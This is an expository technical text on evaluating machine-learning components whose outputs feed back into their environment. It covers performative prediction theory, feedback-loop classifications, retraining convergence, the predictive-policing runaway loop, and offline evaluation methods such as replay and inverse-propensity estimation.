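# Evaluating learned components whose deployment environment responds to their outputs

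## What it means for an environment to respond

A learned component is a part of a software system whose behaviour comes from fitting to data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Recommenders, driving planners, clinical risk scores and language-model assistants all contain one. Evaluators usually run the component on recorded cases, compare its outputs with what happened and report an error rate. This method assumes that the cases would have been the same whatever the component had produced. The assumption is safe for a model that forecasts tomorrow's rain, but it fails when people or machines act on the outputs, because their actions change the data that arrive next, including the data later used to score the component.

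A traffic forecast can change the traffic it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the mathematical theory of predictions that change their own data, describes drivers leaving a concert with a navigation system that predicts the fastest way home. If enough of them take the recommended road, it fills up and is no longer the fastest. The forecast may have been right about the traffic at the time, but publishing it made it wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call such traffic predictions self-negating. Their example of the opposite, a self-fulfilling prediction, is a video platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click.

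Delayed information can make the traffic case much worse. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, Burg et al., 2021) models drivers choosing between two identical roads based on delayed reports of travel time. Drivers crowd onto the road that was faster when it was measured, and the flow shifts back only once the reports catch up. These swings die out if the delay is short, but beyond a critical delay they grow until both roads jam, even at a rate of incoming traffic that the roads carry freely when the reports are current. The results come from equations and simulated vehicles, and the reports are stale measurements rather than learned forecasts, but the mechanism only requires many drivers to act on the same information.

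### The basic terms

In the traffic case, the component is the forecasting model. Its environment is everything outside it that receives its outputs and supplies its inputs: drivers, cars, roads, and the sensors and databases that record travel times. A feedback loop is a causal path from the component's outputs, through the environment, back to its later inputs, its outcomes (the events it tries to predict), or its training data. Here, the forecast affects which routes drivers choose, which affects congestion and then the next travel-time reading.

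An evaluator can test the forecast in two ways. In a fixed-environment test, also called offline or open-loop, the inputs and outcomes do not change in response to the component's outputs. The evaluator gives the model readings from last month's log up to five o'clock and checks its forecast for six o'clock against the log. The drivers in the log could not react to the new forecast, so a model that would send too many drivers down one street can still get a perfect score. In a coupled test, also called online or closed-loop, the environment responds because real or simulated drivers receive the forecasts and can use them to choose their routes.

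A log can contain feedback. If last month's drivers followed an earlier version of the app, the log records their responses to that version. A test on that log still counts as fixed-environment, since nothing in it reacts to the model under test.

### The channels through which outputs return

A component's outputs can feed back to it by changing outcomes, who or what arrives next, what the records contain, or the model itself when its owner retrains it. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, divide these more finely for systems that make decisions about people. They draw the system as a chain. A person arrives from a population with some true characteristic that matters to the decision, such as the ability to repay a loan. Measurement turns that characteristic into recorded features, such as a credit score. The model makes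 a prediction from the features, and a decision follows. Later an outcome appears, and the features and outcome may join the training data. The classification has five loops, each named for the link in this chain that the decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example from Pagan and colleagues | Works without retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who arrives next | Non-native speakers stop using a speech recogniser that serves them badly | Yes |
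| Individual | The person's true characteristics | News recommendations shift a reader's opinion | Yes |
| Feature | The recorded features | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score | Yes |
| Outcome | The event that the model predicts | A high interest rate makes default more likely | The effect does; the loop closes when someone reuses the outcome |
| ML model | The training or validation data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got loans | No |

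Freezing a model's weights therefore does not stop its environment from responding. A recommender that is never retrained can still shift its readers' opinions and then receive different clicks from them. In the speech recogniser example, non-native speakers leave while the model is unchanged. The model gets worse for them only afterwards, when the developer retrains it on the speech of those who remain. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) restates the classification with later training as part of the sampling and individual loops, although the original definitions do not require later training.

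The outcome loop is a borderline case. Pagan and colleagues count it as a loop only if the outcome is used again, for example as data for retraining. The definition given earlier also includes outcomes that are never reused, because they can still affect an evaluation. If a model predicts that a borrower will default and the resulting high interest rate pushes the borrower into default, the model is scored as correct even if no one ever trains on that outcome.

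Retraining alone does not create a feedback loop. A weather model that learns from each new month of observations changes over time, but its forecasts do not affect which observations arrive. Pagan and colleagues treat this as an open-loop system with memory. A loop forms when the model's decisions control which cases enter the data, as when a lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

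Individual and feature loops are hard to tell apart in practice. Applicants who know a college's admission rule may study harder and become better prepared, or they may train for the entrance test and raise only their score. The records look alike, but in the second case the score has become weaker evidence of preparation. Pagan and colleagues classify both responses as adversarial, meaning that people act strategically to get a favourable decision, not necessarily with malice. They acknowledge that many papers they reviewed assume a change in the person but seem meant to describe only a change in the features.

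They also simulated a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups. In the run with a sampling loop, one group was on average less interested in the item offered, users who did not get the recommendation left, and newcomers came from each group in proportion to its current share. The less interested group fell from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps. In the run with a feature loop, the system started out underestimating one group's interest, but each recommendation produced new evidence and the bias faded to about zero. A loop can therefore correct an error as well as entrench one. However, the simulated recommender retrained after every round, so the runs do not show what a loop does without retraining. The size of the drop to 89 also depends partly on the assumed rule for newcomers.

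The classification came from a review of 27 papers, many about fairness, and it describes effects on one person at a time. A traffic jam fits it only loosely, because each driver's travel time depends on the forecasts given to all the other drivers.

### The feedback effect as a difference

A jam on a road that a forecast recommended does not prove that the forecast caused it. In May 2025 Google Maps showed motorways across Germany as closed when they were open. According to TechSpot's *German roads thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed* (2025), a huge number of users took alternative routes, and the smaller roads jammed. But many Germans were also travelling that day because it was the start of a four-day holiday break. The false closures were a map error, not a learned forecast, but they raise the same problem, because some of the traffic on the smaller roads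 would have been there anyway.

The feedback effect is the difference between what happens when the outputs reach the environment and what would have happened, with the same background, had someone withheld them. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, give this a formula, which for one item and two successive days comes to

feedback = ŷ₂[ŷ₁] − ŷ₂[∅]

Here ŷ₁ is today's prediction and ŷ₂ is tomorrow's. The brackets show what the system has published. In the first term this is ŷ₁, and in the second the system has never published any prediction. One example is a search engine with a classifier for "newsy" results, which has learned to associate news with clicks. The engine features results that the classifier marks as newsy, featured results get more clicks, and the clicks raise the next newsiness score. Suppose a result scores 0.6 today and 0.8 tomorrow,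 but would have reached 0.7 without being featured because the story was growing anyway. The feedback is then 0.1, although the score rose by 0.2. The model's weights stay fixed, so this definition covers feedback loops that don't require retraining.

No one can observe the same day's result both with and without the component's output, but a simulation can run both cases. In the two-road model of Krall and colleagues, traffic settles into free flow if drivers get no information and jams if they get information that is too old, so the whole jam is a feedback effect. Outside a simulation, the result without the output has to be estimated, and even a simple count can depend on such an estimate. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), which derives error bounds for models that change their own data, uses the number of drivers who changed route because of a prediction and treats that number as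 observable. But a log shows only the route a driver took, and identifying a change also requires knowing the route the driver would have taken without the prediction.

"Withheld" also needs a definition because, as Wager and colleagues point out, it may be unclear what should happen in a large software system when the predictor is switched off. A bank without its risk score might go back to an older score, rely on loan officers' judgement, or stop lending. Each of these gives a different second term, and so a different feedback effect for the same model.

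The same subtraction applies to a whole dataset. Model-induced shift is the change in the data distribution that deploying the component causes. Background shift is the change that would have happened without the deployment, for instance because of a recession.

### A first example: loan defaults

Take an invented bank that launches a default-prediction model in one region. Before the launch 5% of its loans there default, and afterwards 8%. In a comparable region without the model the rate rises from 5% to 7% over the same period. A simple before-and-after comparison blames the model for 3 points. Subtracting the other region's rise leaves

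(8 − 5) − (7 − 5) = 1 point.

The calculation assumes that the regions would have moved in parallel without the model and that they do not affect each other. The first assumption fails if, for example, a factory closure in the first region would have pushed its defaults up to 7.5% regardless, in which case the model accounts for only half a point. The second fails if applicants whom the model turned away borrowed next door and defaulted, adding half a point to that region's rise. The true background rise is then 1.5 points, and the model's effect is also 1.5 points. The four percentages would be the same in all of these cases, and they can't be used to estimate how far two similar regions drift apart by chance.

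The single point also doesn't show how the model affected the default rate. Higher interest rates for applicants with poor scores may have driven some of them into default. Or the model may have approved a different set of people, which would change the default rate without changing any borrower's behavior.

### A second example: amplification

The loan calculation adds the background and the model's effect together. Many loops multiply instead. Let x be the rise in clicks on a news story, s the part that comes from an outside event, and g the loop gain, meaning the extra clicks that each click brings about through better placement. Then

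x = s + gx, which gives x = s / (1 − g).

With s = 1 and g = 0.5, the event brings 1 unit of clicks, better placement adds 0.5, those clicks add another 0.25, and so on, for a total of x = 2.

Setting g to 0 cuts the loop and lowers x from 2 to 1, so feedback seems to account for half of x. Setting s to 0 removes the event and lowers x from 2 to 0, so the event seems to account for all of it. These shares add up to 150% because one of the two units exists only when the event and the loop are both present, and each calculation counts that unit.

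Saying how much of a change is due to feedback therefore requires stating the comparison. "Half the rise is due to feedback" is incomplete unless the reader knows that the event stayed in place. A complete version is "With the event present, cutting the loop would lower the rise from 2 to 1." The claim should also include the length of the test. After one pass round the loop, x has reached only 1.5, so a test stopped there would measure an effect of 0.5 instead of 1.

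The loan figures also fit this equation, since a background rise of 2 points and a gain of one third give a total rise of 3 points. So the bank's model may add 1 point whatever the economy does, or it may add 50% to any background rise. One comparison between two regions is not enough to determine which. In a year with no background rise, the model would add 1 point of defaults in the first case and none in the second.

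In systems theory, a positive loop amplifies its inputs and a negative loop dampens them, whether or not the result is welcome. With g = −0.5, the same event would raise x by only two thirds of a unit, less than it would without the loop. The sign alone does not determine whether a system is stable. The traffic loop is negative because a crowded road repels drivers, but with enough delay it still swings out of control. The clicks equation is linear with positive feedback, yet it settles at 2 because its gain is below 1. Pagan and colleagues also note that negative loops can be unstable, but they overstate the case when they write that positive feedback is guaranteed to make a linear system unstable.

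### A warning about "endogenous"

Papers on drift, meaning change in a data distribution over time, often classify changes as endogenous or exogenous. Pagan and colleagues, as well as Fybish and Susnjak, call a shift endogenous if the deployed model caused it. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, use the word for any change in how one variable inside a causal model depends on others, whatever the cause. For example, when a patient becomes resistant to a drug, the link between dose and effect changes, which is endogenous drift in their sense even if no predictive model is involved in the patient's care.

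A shift caused by a model's outputs can also be labeled exogenous. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, a triage model alters which patients come to a hospital, and they call this shift endogenous. The scheme of Barboza and colleagues would class the same shift as exogenous if patient arrivals have no causes within the causal graph. *Performative Learning Theory* uses the terms in a third way, calling people's strategic responses to a model endogenous and the effects of treatments exogenous, although the model's predictions set off both. When a paper follows the usage of Barboza and colleagues, a report of "endogenous drift" is not by itself evidence of a feedback loop.

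## Mathematical models of prediction that changes its own data

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the course of an economy. His reason, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, was that a forecast published with authority and reach leads people to buy, sell or invest differently, which changes the outcome. He believed that this difficulty separates predictions about society in general from predictions about nature.

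In 1954 two papers showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where voters may flock to the predicted winner or rally to the underdog. In the one-dimensional case, let ŷ be the published forecast of a candidate's vote share, from 0 to 1, and let R(ŷ) be the share the candidate wins once voters have seen it. The forecast is correct if R(ŷ) = ŷ. Since a vote share must lie between 0 and 1, the gap R(ŷ) − ŷ can't be negative at ŷ = 0 or positive at ŷ = 1. If R is continuous, the gap must therefore be zero for some forecast. Suppose an underdog effect gives R(ŷ) = 0.6 − 0.2ŷ. A published forecast of 60% would then lead to a 48% share, while a forecast of 50% would be correct.

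The argument proves that a correct forecast exists, but not that it is unique or that a pollster could find it. A strong bandwagon effect can make several different forecasts self-fulfilling, and then the pollster's choice among them helps decide the election. The argument also requires R to be continuous. If some of a candidate's supporters stay at home as soon as the forecast reaches one half, R might drop there from 0.6 to 0.4, and no published forecast would come true.

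### From one forecast to a fitted model

Computer scientists studied special cases of this problem before they had a general theory. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), which applies the theory to retrained language models, lists work on people who game a classifier, on fairness and on data drift. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the general framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They kept the usual goal of machine learning, a low average loss (the penalty for errors), but allowed the choice of model to change the data.

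In an invented example of the framework, a video service uses a single number θ ≥ 0 to predict how many minutes a week each viewer will spend on a new series. The service displays the series more prominently when θ is higher, so people watch more. When the service deploys θ, viewing times have mean 10 + 0.5θ and variance 100 + θ. The loss is the squared error, (y − θ)², where y is the time a viewer actually spends.

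The distribution map D(θ) gives the data distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. Each data point z is a pair (x, y) of features and an outcome, and in general deployment may change either. An applicant who games a credit score changes x. In outcome performativity, a prediction about an individual changes only that individual's y, as when a school gives extra help to a student whom a model rates as unlikely to graduate. This case is easier to evaluate because the old features are still representative and the evaluator lacks only the outcomes under the new predictions.

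Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of model θ on the data that results from deploying model φ. Average squared error equals the variance plus the squared gap between the mean and the prediction, so for the video service

Risk(θ, D(φ)) = 100 + φ + (10 + 0.5φ − θ)².

The performative risk of a model θ is its risk on D(θ), the data distribution that results from deploying it: PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)). A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all available models. A performatively stable model, θ_PS, has the lowest risk of all available models on the fixed distribution D(θ_PS), so retraining on that distribution returns the same model.

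Retraining means collecting data under the current model θₖ and deploying the model that fits them best:

θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₖ)).

The mean is the single prediction that minimizes squared loss, so the service moves from θₖ to 10 + 0.5θₖ. Starting from 0, it deploys 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, approaching the stable point 20, at which the prediction equals the resulting mean. The click loop formula x = s/(1 − g) gives the same value with s = 10 and g = 0.5.

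The optimal model is 18, with a performative risk of 118 + (19 − 18)² = 119, compared with 120 for model 20. Model 18 predicts one minute too few on average, but viewing times vary less than under model 20, and the lower variance outweighs the error. The service would not stay at 18 if it retrained. On the data from model 18, a prediction of 19 scores 118, which is better than 119, but once deployed it scores 119.25. Retraining from 0 passes close to the optimum and then moves away from it. The performative risk falls from 200 to 135, 121.25 and 119.06, then climbs back towards 120.

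In the setting Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon studied, a correct forecast leaves no error, so they did not need to separate stability from optimality. A model that assigns one number to many different viewers always leaves some error, and deploying the model can change the size of that error.

### When retraining converges

The convergence theorem needs a measure of how strongly the data respond. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

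W₁(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖.

The right-hand side contains the ordinary distance between the two parameter vectors. W₁ is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, W₁ is the smallest average distance the grains must travel to turn one pile into the other. For the video service, each unit of θ moves the mean by half a minute and widens the spread slightly. If the distribution otherwise keeps its shape, ε is between 0.5 and 0.503.

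There are also two conditions on the loss:

- It is γ-strongly convex in θ, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ.
- It is β-smooth, meaning that its slope in θ changes by at most β when the data point or the parameters move by one unit.

For squared loss on a single number, γ and β are both 2. The theorem states that if ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable point and retraining converges to it from any starting model, with

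‖θₖ − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

For the video service, εβ/γ is about one half, and the distance to 20 does halve each time, from 20 to 10, 5 and 2.5.

The proof compares retraining from two models, θ and φ. Let G(θ) and G(φ) be the models that retraining produces from them. On the data from φ, the average slope of the loss at G(φ) is zero, because G(φ) is the minimum there (assuming it isn't at the edge of the allowed range). On the data from θ the minimum is at G(θ) instead, and strong convexity makes the average slope at G(φ) at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖. The slopes differ only because the data differ. The two datasets are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart, and each unit of that distance changes the slope by at most β. Therefore

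γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖.

Dividing by γ shows that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

Perdomo and colleagues show that convergence can fail if any one of the assumptions is missing. Suppose the loss is βyθ, which is linear in θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is y = εθ. From any starting point except 0, retraining jumps to one end of the range and then alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. Convergence also fails if the outcome responds too strongly to the prediction. If the mean viewing time were 10 + θ instead of 10 + 0.5θ, the service would deploy 10, 20, 30 and so on without limit. If it were 10 − θ, the service would alternate between 0 and 10. A map with a jump may have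 no stable point. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 when θ is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining always gives the wrong answer and alternates between 0 and 1.

Despite these counterexamples, retraining can still converge when ε is too large for the theorem. For example, if viewing times are normally distributed with the original mean of 10 + 0.5θ, but with a standard deviation that rises by 2 for each unit of θ, then ε is above 1 and the theorem no longer applies. Retraining still converges to 20, passing through 10, 15 and 17.5, because under squared loss only the mean affects the next model.

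Convergence also guarantees little about a model's quality. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. This bound is useful when ε is small. But if outcomes and predictions under squared loss are confined to a range of width w, then L is 2w and the bound is 2wε. At ε = 0.5 the bound equals the full width of the range, so it doesn't narrow down where the optimum lies.

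A developer can force convergence by adding a penalty on large parameters, which increases γ. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that this can remove the meaningful equilibria. Suppose the mean viewing time is 10 + 1.5θ minutes, so that ordinary retraining diverges. With a penalty of θ² added to the loss, retraining converges to a prediction of 20 minutes, which is half the 40 minutes that viewers then watch on average.

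### Learning and steering

Suppose the service has data from model φ and is considering model θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the candidate's performative risk into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Reducing Risk(θ, D(φ)) is called learning, because it means fitting current conditions better. The bracketed term is called steering, and it is the change in risk from moving the data to a new distribution. The equation is true by definition, but it shows that a model can achieve low error either by describing people well or by making them easier to predict.

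A fixed-environment test measures only the learning part. Its data come from D(φ), and steering depends on D(θ), which doesn't exist until someone deploys θ. With data from model 0, the video service gets these results:

| Candidate | Learning: score on data from model 0 | Steering | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | +35 | 135 |
| 18 | 164 | −45 | 119 |
| 20 | 200 | −80 | 120 |

The offline test ranks model 10 first and model 20 last, but after deployment model 20 beats model 10 by 15 points. Model 10 matches the old mean, but deploying it raises the mean to 15 and the variance by 10. This adds 35 points to its error, 25 from the shift in the mean and 10 from the variance. Model 20 predicts 10 minutes too high on the old data, but deploying it raises mean viewing to match its prediction, which removes 100 points of squared error and adds 20 of variance. Collecting more data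 under model 0 would only make the offline error estimates of 100 for model 10 and 200 for model 20 more precise.

An offline test can also mislead a service that has already reached its stable point. On data from model 20, model 20 scores 120 and model 18 scores 124, so the test ranks the deployed model above the optimum. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that stability is easy to check by fitting a new model to current data and seeing whether it does better than the deployed one. Optimality is harder to check because current data do not generally show how other models would perform once deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

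Offline testing still works for small updates. Steering is zero for the model that produced the data and at most Lε‖θ − φ‖ for any other model. A developer who changes the parameters only slightly, in an environment known to respond weakly, can trust the offline score to within that margin. The margin grows with the size of the change, so the test is least reliable for a completely new model.

A large steering effect is not necessarily good for the people being predicted. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends on a feature X, equal to 1 or −1, and on the prediction. If the base bias is 0.1 and the response is 0.2, a model that predicts a 0.5 + θ chance of heads when X = 1 makes the true chance 0.6 + 0.2θ. The stable model predicts 62.5%, which is also the true chance. The optimal model predicts 66.7%, while the true chance is 63.3%. Its estimate of the chance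 is less accurate, but it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. If the coin stood for a person's risk of default, the model with the lowest performative risk would be overconfident and would widen the differences between borrowers' risks of default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "performative power" for how far a platform can push people in this way.

Steering also differs slightly from the feedback effect defined earlier, because it compares two deployments rather than comparing publishing a prediction with withholding it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't include the case where no model is deployed. For the video service, even θ = 0 is a forecast of zero minutes, so it can't represent having no model.

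### When only the records change

A prediction can distort its own data without affecting the events it predicts. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) models a police force with one officer and two areas, A and B. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen with probability proportional to the number of crimes already recorded there. The officer discovers a crime with probability λ_A in area A or λ_B in area B, and adds it to the records. Patrols in this model affect which crimes enter the data, but not the crimes themselves.

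The model is an urn with balls of two colours, one ball for each recorded crime. Drawing a ball decides where the officer goes, and a discovery adds another ball of the same colour. Let N be the number of balls and p the share that belongs to A, which is also the chance of a patrol in A. The records gain an A ball with probability pλ_A, and this raises p by (1 − p)/(N + 1). They gain a B ball with probability (1 − p)λ_B, which lowers p by p/(N + 1). The expected daily change in p is therefore

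p(1 − p)(λ_A − λ_B)/(N + 1).

Area A's share of patrols grows whenever λ_A exceeds λ_B, however small the difference, and the drift stops only when p reaches 0 or 1. The correct share, λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B), does not appear in the formula. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, Ensign and colleagues prove that the patrols end up entirely in B, although a proportional allocation would give B only 52.4%. If the two rates are equal, there is no drift, but the share settles at a random value that depends on the initial records and the early draws, rather than at one half. Starting from one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely.

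The proof concerns the long run, which can take an extremely long time to reach. N grows as crimes accumulate, so each new record counts for less. If we average out the luck of individual draws, area B in the 10% and 11% example goes from half the patrols to nine tenths only after its record count has multiplied by 9¹¹, or about 31 billion. Chance would matter far more than drift over any realistic period. The drift is faster when the crime rates differ more, and it doesn't slow down in the same way if the system discards old records, because N stops growing. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions with drug-crime estimates for Oakland, California. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents and gave each record a 1% probability of disappearing per round. Over 1,000 days, the urn moved towards sending every patrol to the busier area, although that area's correct share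 was 56.7%.

Once every patrol goes to B, all discovered crime is in B. A fixed-environment test on those records would give a perfect score to the forecast that all recorded crime will be in B. An evaluator with only the records can't tell that the forecast doesn't match where crime occurs.

The proposed correction is to discard some of the discoveries. If the police spend 90% of their days in A, the system drops 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. In general, if p is the share of days spent in A, the system keeps an A record with probability 1 − p and a B record with probability p. New A and B balls then arrive with probabilities p(1 − p)λ_A and p(1 − p)λ_B. The common factor cancels, so balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates and the share of patrols converges to the correct value. Survey statisticians achieve the same thing by weighting each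 observation by the inverse of its chance of being included.

The method works without access to the model's internals. Ensign and colleagues applied it to the input of PredPol, a commercial policing system, in one-year simulations. PredPol's allocations stayed noisy but appeared to fluctuate around the correct share, whereas without the correction they varied wildly between runs and did not converge to that share. The correction requires only the probability of each patrol, which a department knows if it assigns patrols by a recorded lottery but may not know if commanders override the system.

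Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop because they enter the records regardless of where officers are. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight in the 10% and 11% example, the paper's formula gives A a long-run share of 46.4%, close to the correct 47.6%. With the Oakland rates, the busier area would get about 60% instead of the correct 56.7%. Reports therefore prevent total concentration but leave an error that grows with the difference in crime rates, and the paper notes that predictive policing is most useful when that difference is large. The calculation assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate. If people in one area distrust the police and rarely call, the reports are also biased, and discarding patrol records doesn't fix that.

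A lending model can change how applicants behave, and the applicants it rejects leave no repayment data. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining only on the observed cases can undermine the guarantee of convergence to a stable model. They propose training against the worst case within a confidence interval for each applicant's chance of a positive label. Under an assumption about how much those chances can shift, data from previously accepted applicants narrow the intervals over time.

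### Relaxing the assumptions

Under the distribution map of 2020, deploying the same model always gives the same data distribution, whatever came before, and the framework does not model how long the change takes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* contrasts traffic, which may settle within hours of a new navigation system, with loan applicants, who may need years to learn how to respond to a lender's model. It describes an extension in which the next distribution depends on both the model and the current distribution. In this extension, a model is stable only if people have stopped adapting to it and it is the best model for the data they produce.

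The speed of adaptation can change the result of a coupled test. Suppose that each week the video service's viewers close half of the remaining gap to their eventual mean and variance, starting from the data for model 0. After one week, model 10 scores 111.25 and model 20 scores 135, which ranks them in the same order as the offline test. After two weeks they score 121.56 and 121.25, so model 20 is barely ahead, and their eventual scores are 135 and 120. Ending the test after one week would have led to choosing the wrong model, even though real viewers were responding to each model.

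The original map also leaves out background shift. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add it by mixing two sources of data:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ.

Here Pₜ is a distribution that changes over time for outside reasons, and αₜ, from 0 to 1, is its share of the data in round t. Because only part of the data responds to the model, retraining can work with a stronger response, and the condition becomes ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest αₜ in any round. But the stable point now moves as the data changes, so retraining has to follow it. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss, compared with deploying the stable model in every round, is at most a constant times the sum of the initial distance to the stable point and the total distance that point moves. Retraining therefore works well if Pₜ changes slowly but can do badly if it changes fast.

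Suppose half of the service's viewers use an older version of the app that ignores the forecast, and they watch for 10 minutes on average. The overall mean is 10 + 0.25θ and the stable point is 13.3. If a school holiday raises the older app's average to 14 minutes, the stable point moves to 16 although no one's response to the forecast has changed. An evaluator who sees the retrained model's forecast rise could mistake the holiday's effect for feedback. Lee and Zrnic's bound limits the loss in this situation, but it does not measure how much of the movement the model caused.

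Anagnostides and colleagues show that when responses are strong enough for εβ/γ to exceed 1, even slightly, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with many possible strategies. Researchers doubt that any efficient algorithm exists for that task. The result holds even for squared loss and a mean that changes linearly with θ, but it describes the worst case for models with many parameters. With one parameter and a known linear map, solving a single equation gives the stable point, even if retraining would overshoot it.

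In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) achieve approximate stability by choosing at random among several models. They use no-regret learning algorithms, whose average loss over time is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. If the developer records all the models such an algorithm produces and deploys one of them at random each time, the mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no fixed model would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture generates. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond, so it covers abrupt changes in response, such as when schools intervene once a student's predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo also extend the proof to environments where the response depends on every earlier model.

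The example in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 shows why this works. Suppose the developer retrains on all the data so far instead of only the latest batch. Starting from 0, the models are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching one half. The outcome is 1 about half of the time, so no fixed prediction beats one half on the accumulated data. In this case the mixture also approaches the performative optimum, but Farina and Perdomo note that this is not true in general. A stable mixture can still have high performative risk. The method may also need many deployments, each of which affects real people. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) studies how to reach stability with few deployments when responses are strong.

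Finding the optimum, or predicting what a new model will do, requires knowing the distribution map. Theorists usually assume one. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but they simulated the applicants' reactions with a formula, and simulations of recommenders likewise depend on assumptions about users. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* states that no known study has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world. The survey adds that such a dataset would cover only the models someone had tried, and that collecting it could be expensive or unethical.

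Some error remains when the map is known only approximately. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) studies a learner who has only pre-deployment data and knows the map's parameters only to within certain intervals. The paper's error bound contains a term proportional to the uncertainty in those parameters, and more pre-deployment data can't eliminate that term. The video service would face this problem if it knew only that each unit of θ adds between 0.4 and 0.6 minutes to the mean. At θ = 0 the mean is 10 minutes for every value in that range, so data from that deployment can't narrow the range, but the stable point is 16.7 if the value is 0.4 and 25 if it is 0.6.

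## Tests that hold the environment fixed

Developers usually have to choose between models before deploying them. They can score the candidates on records from an earlier system, or run a candidate live and hide its outputs. Either way, they measure how well a candidate predicts the existing environment (learning), but not how its outputs would change that environment (steering). Four test designs are common.

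| Design | What stays frozen | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Recorded inputs and outcomes | The model's prediction for each case |
| Replay of logged sessions | The recorded sequence of events | The component's choice at each step, and whatever it remembers or learns on the way |
| Off-policy estimation | Recorded actions and the responses to them | The weight of each record in the average |
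| Silent running | The link from outputs to environment, which stays cut | Everything else, including who arrives and how data reach the model |

In silent running the environment keeps changing, so "fixed" means only that it does not react to the component under test.

### Held-out data and replay

For a held-out test, the developer typically splits recorded cases at random, fits the model to 80% of them and scores it on the other 20%. Both parts come from the same period and the same deployed system, so a good score means the model has learned patterns that carry over to similar cases. Testing on cases from a later period than the training data also exposes the model to background shift.

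In replay, the evaluator steps through a recorded session in order and gives the component the inputs that arrived at each moment. This suits components that remember earlier inputs or learn as they go. But the component's outputs don't change the rest of the recording. If a driving planner steers slightly too far left, the next frame puts it back on the human driver's path, so its errors never build up.

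Recommenders have a further problem, because the log records how readers responded to the articles the site displayed, not to the ones a new algorithm would have chosen. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) proposes a solution for sites that can pick articles uniformly at random for a while. The evaluator replays that log and keeps only the events where the new algorithm picks the article that the reader saw. Because the site chose those articles at random, the click rate in the remaining events is a fair estimate of the new algorithm's click rate. This method uses up data quickly. *contextual* (2018), which describes a software package for such tests, points out that with ten articles to choose from, a log of 10,000 events leaves about 1,000.

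### Reweighting a log

Off-policy estimation also works when the old system favoured some actions over others. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each context x. Call the policy that produced the log μ and the new one π, and let r(x, a) be the average reward, such as clicks, for taking action a in context x. The value of the new policy is

V(π) = E[Σₐ π(a|x) r(x, a)],

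where E averages over contexts. Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(a|x) gives

V(π) = E[Σₐ μ(a|x) · (π(a|x)/μ(a|x)) · r(x, a)].

The sum now weights the actions by how often the old policy took them, which is how they appear in the log. Averaging over the n logged events therefore estimates V(π):

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ · π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/μ(aᵢ|xᵢ).

This is the inverse-propensity estimator, where "propensity" means the logged action's probability under μ. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) traces it to Horvitz and Thompson (1952). The estimator doesn't need a model of how rewards depend on contexts and actions.

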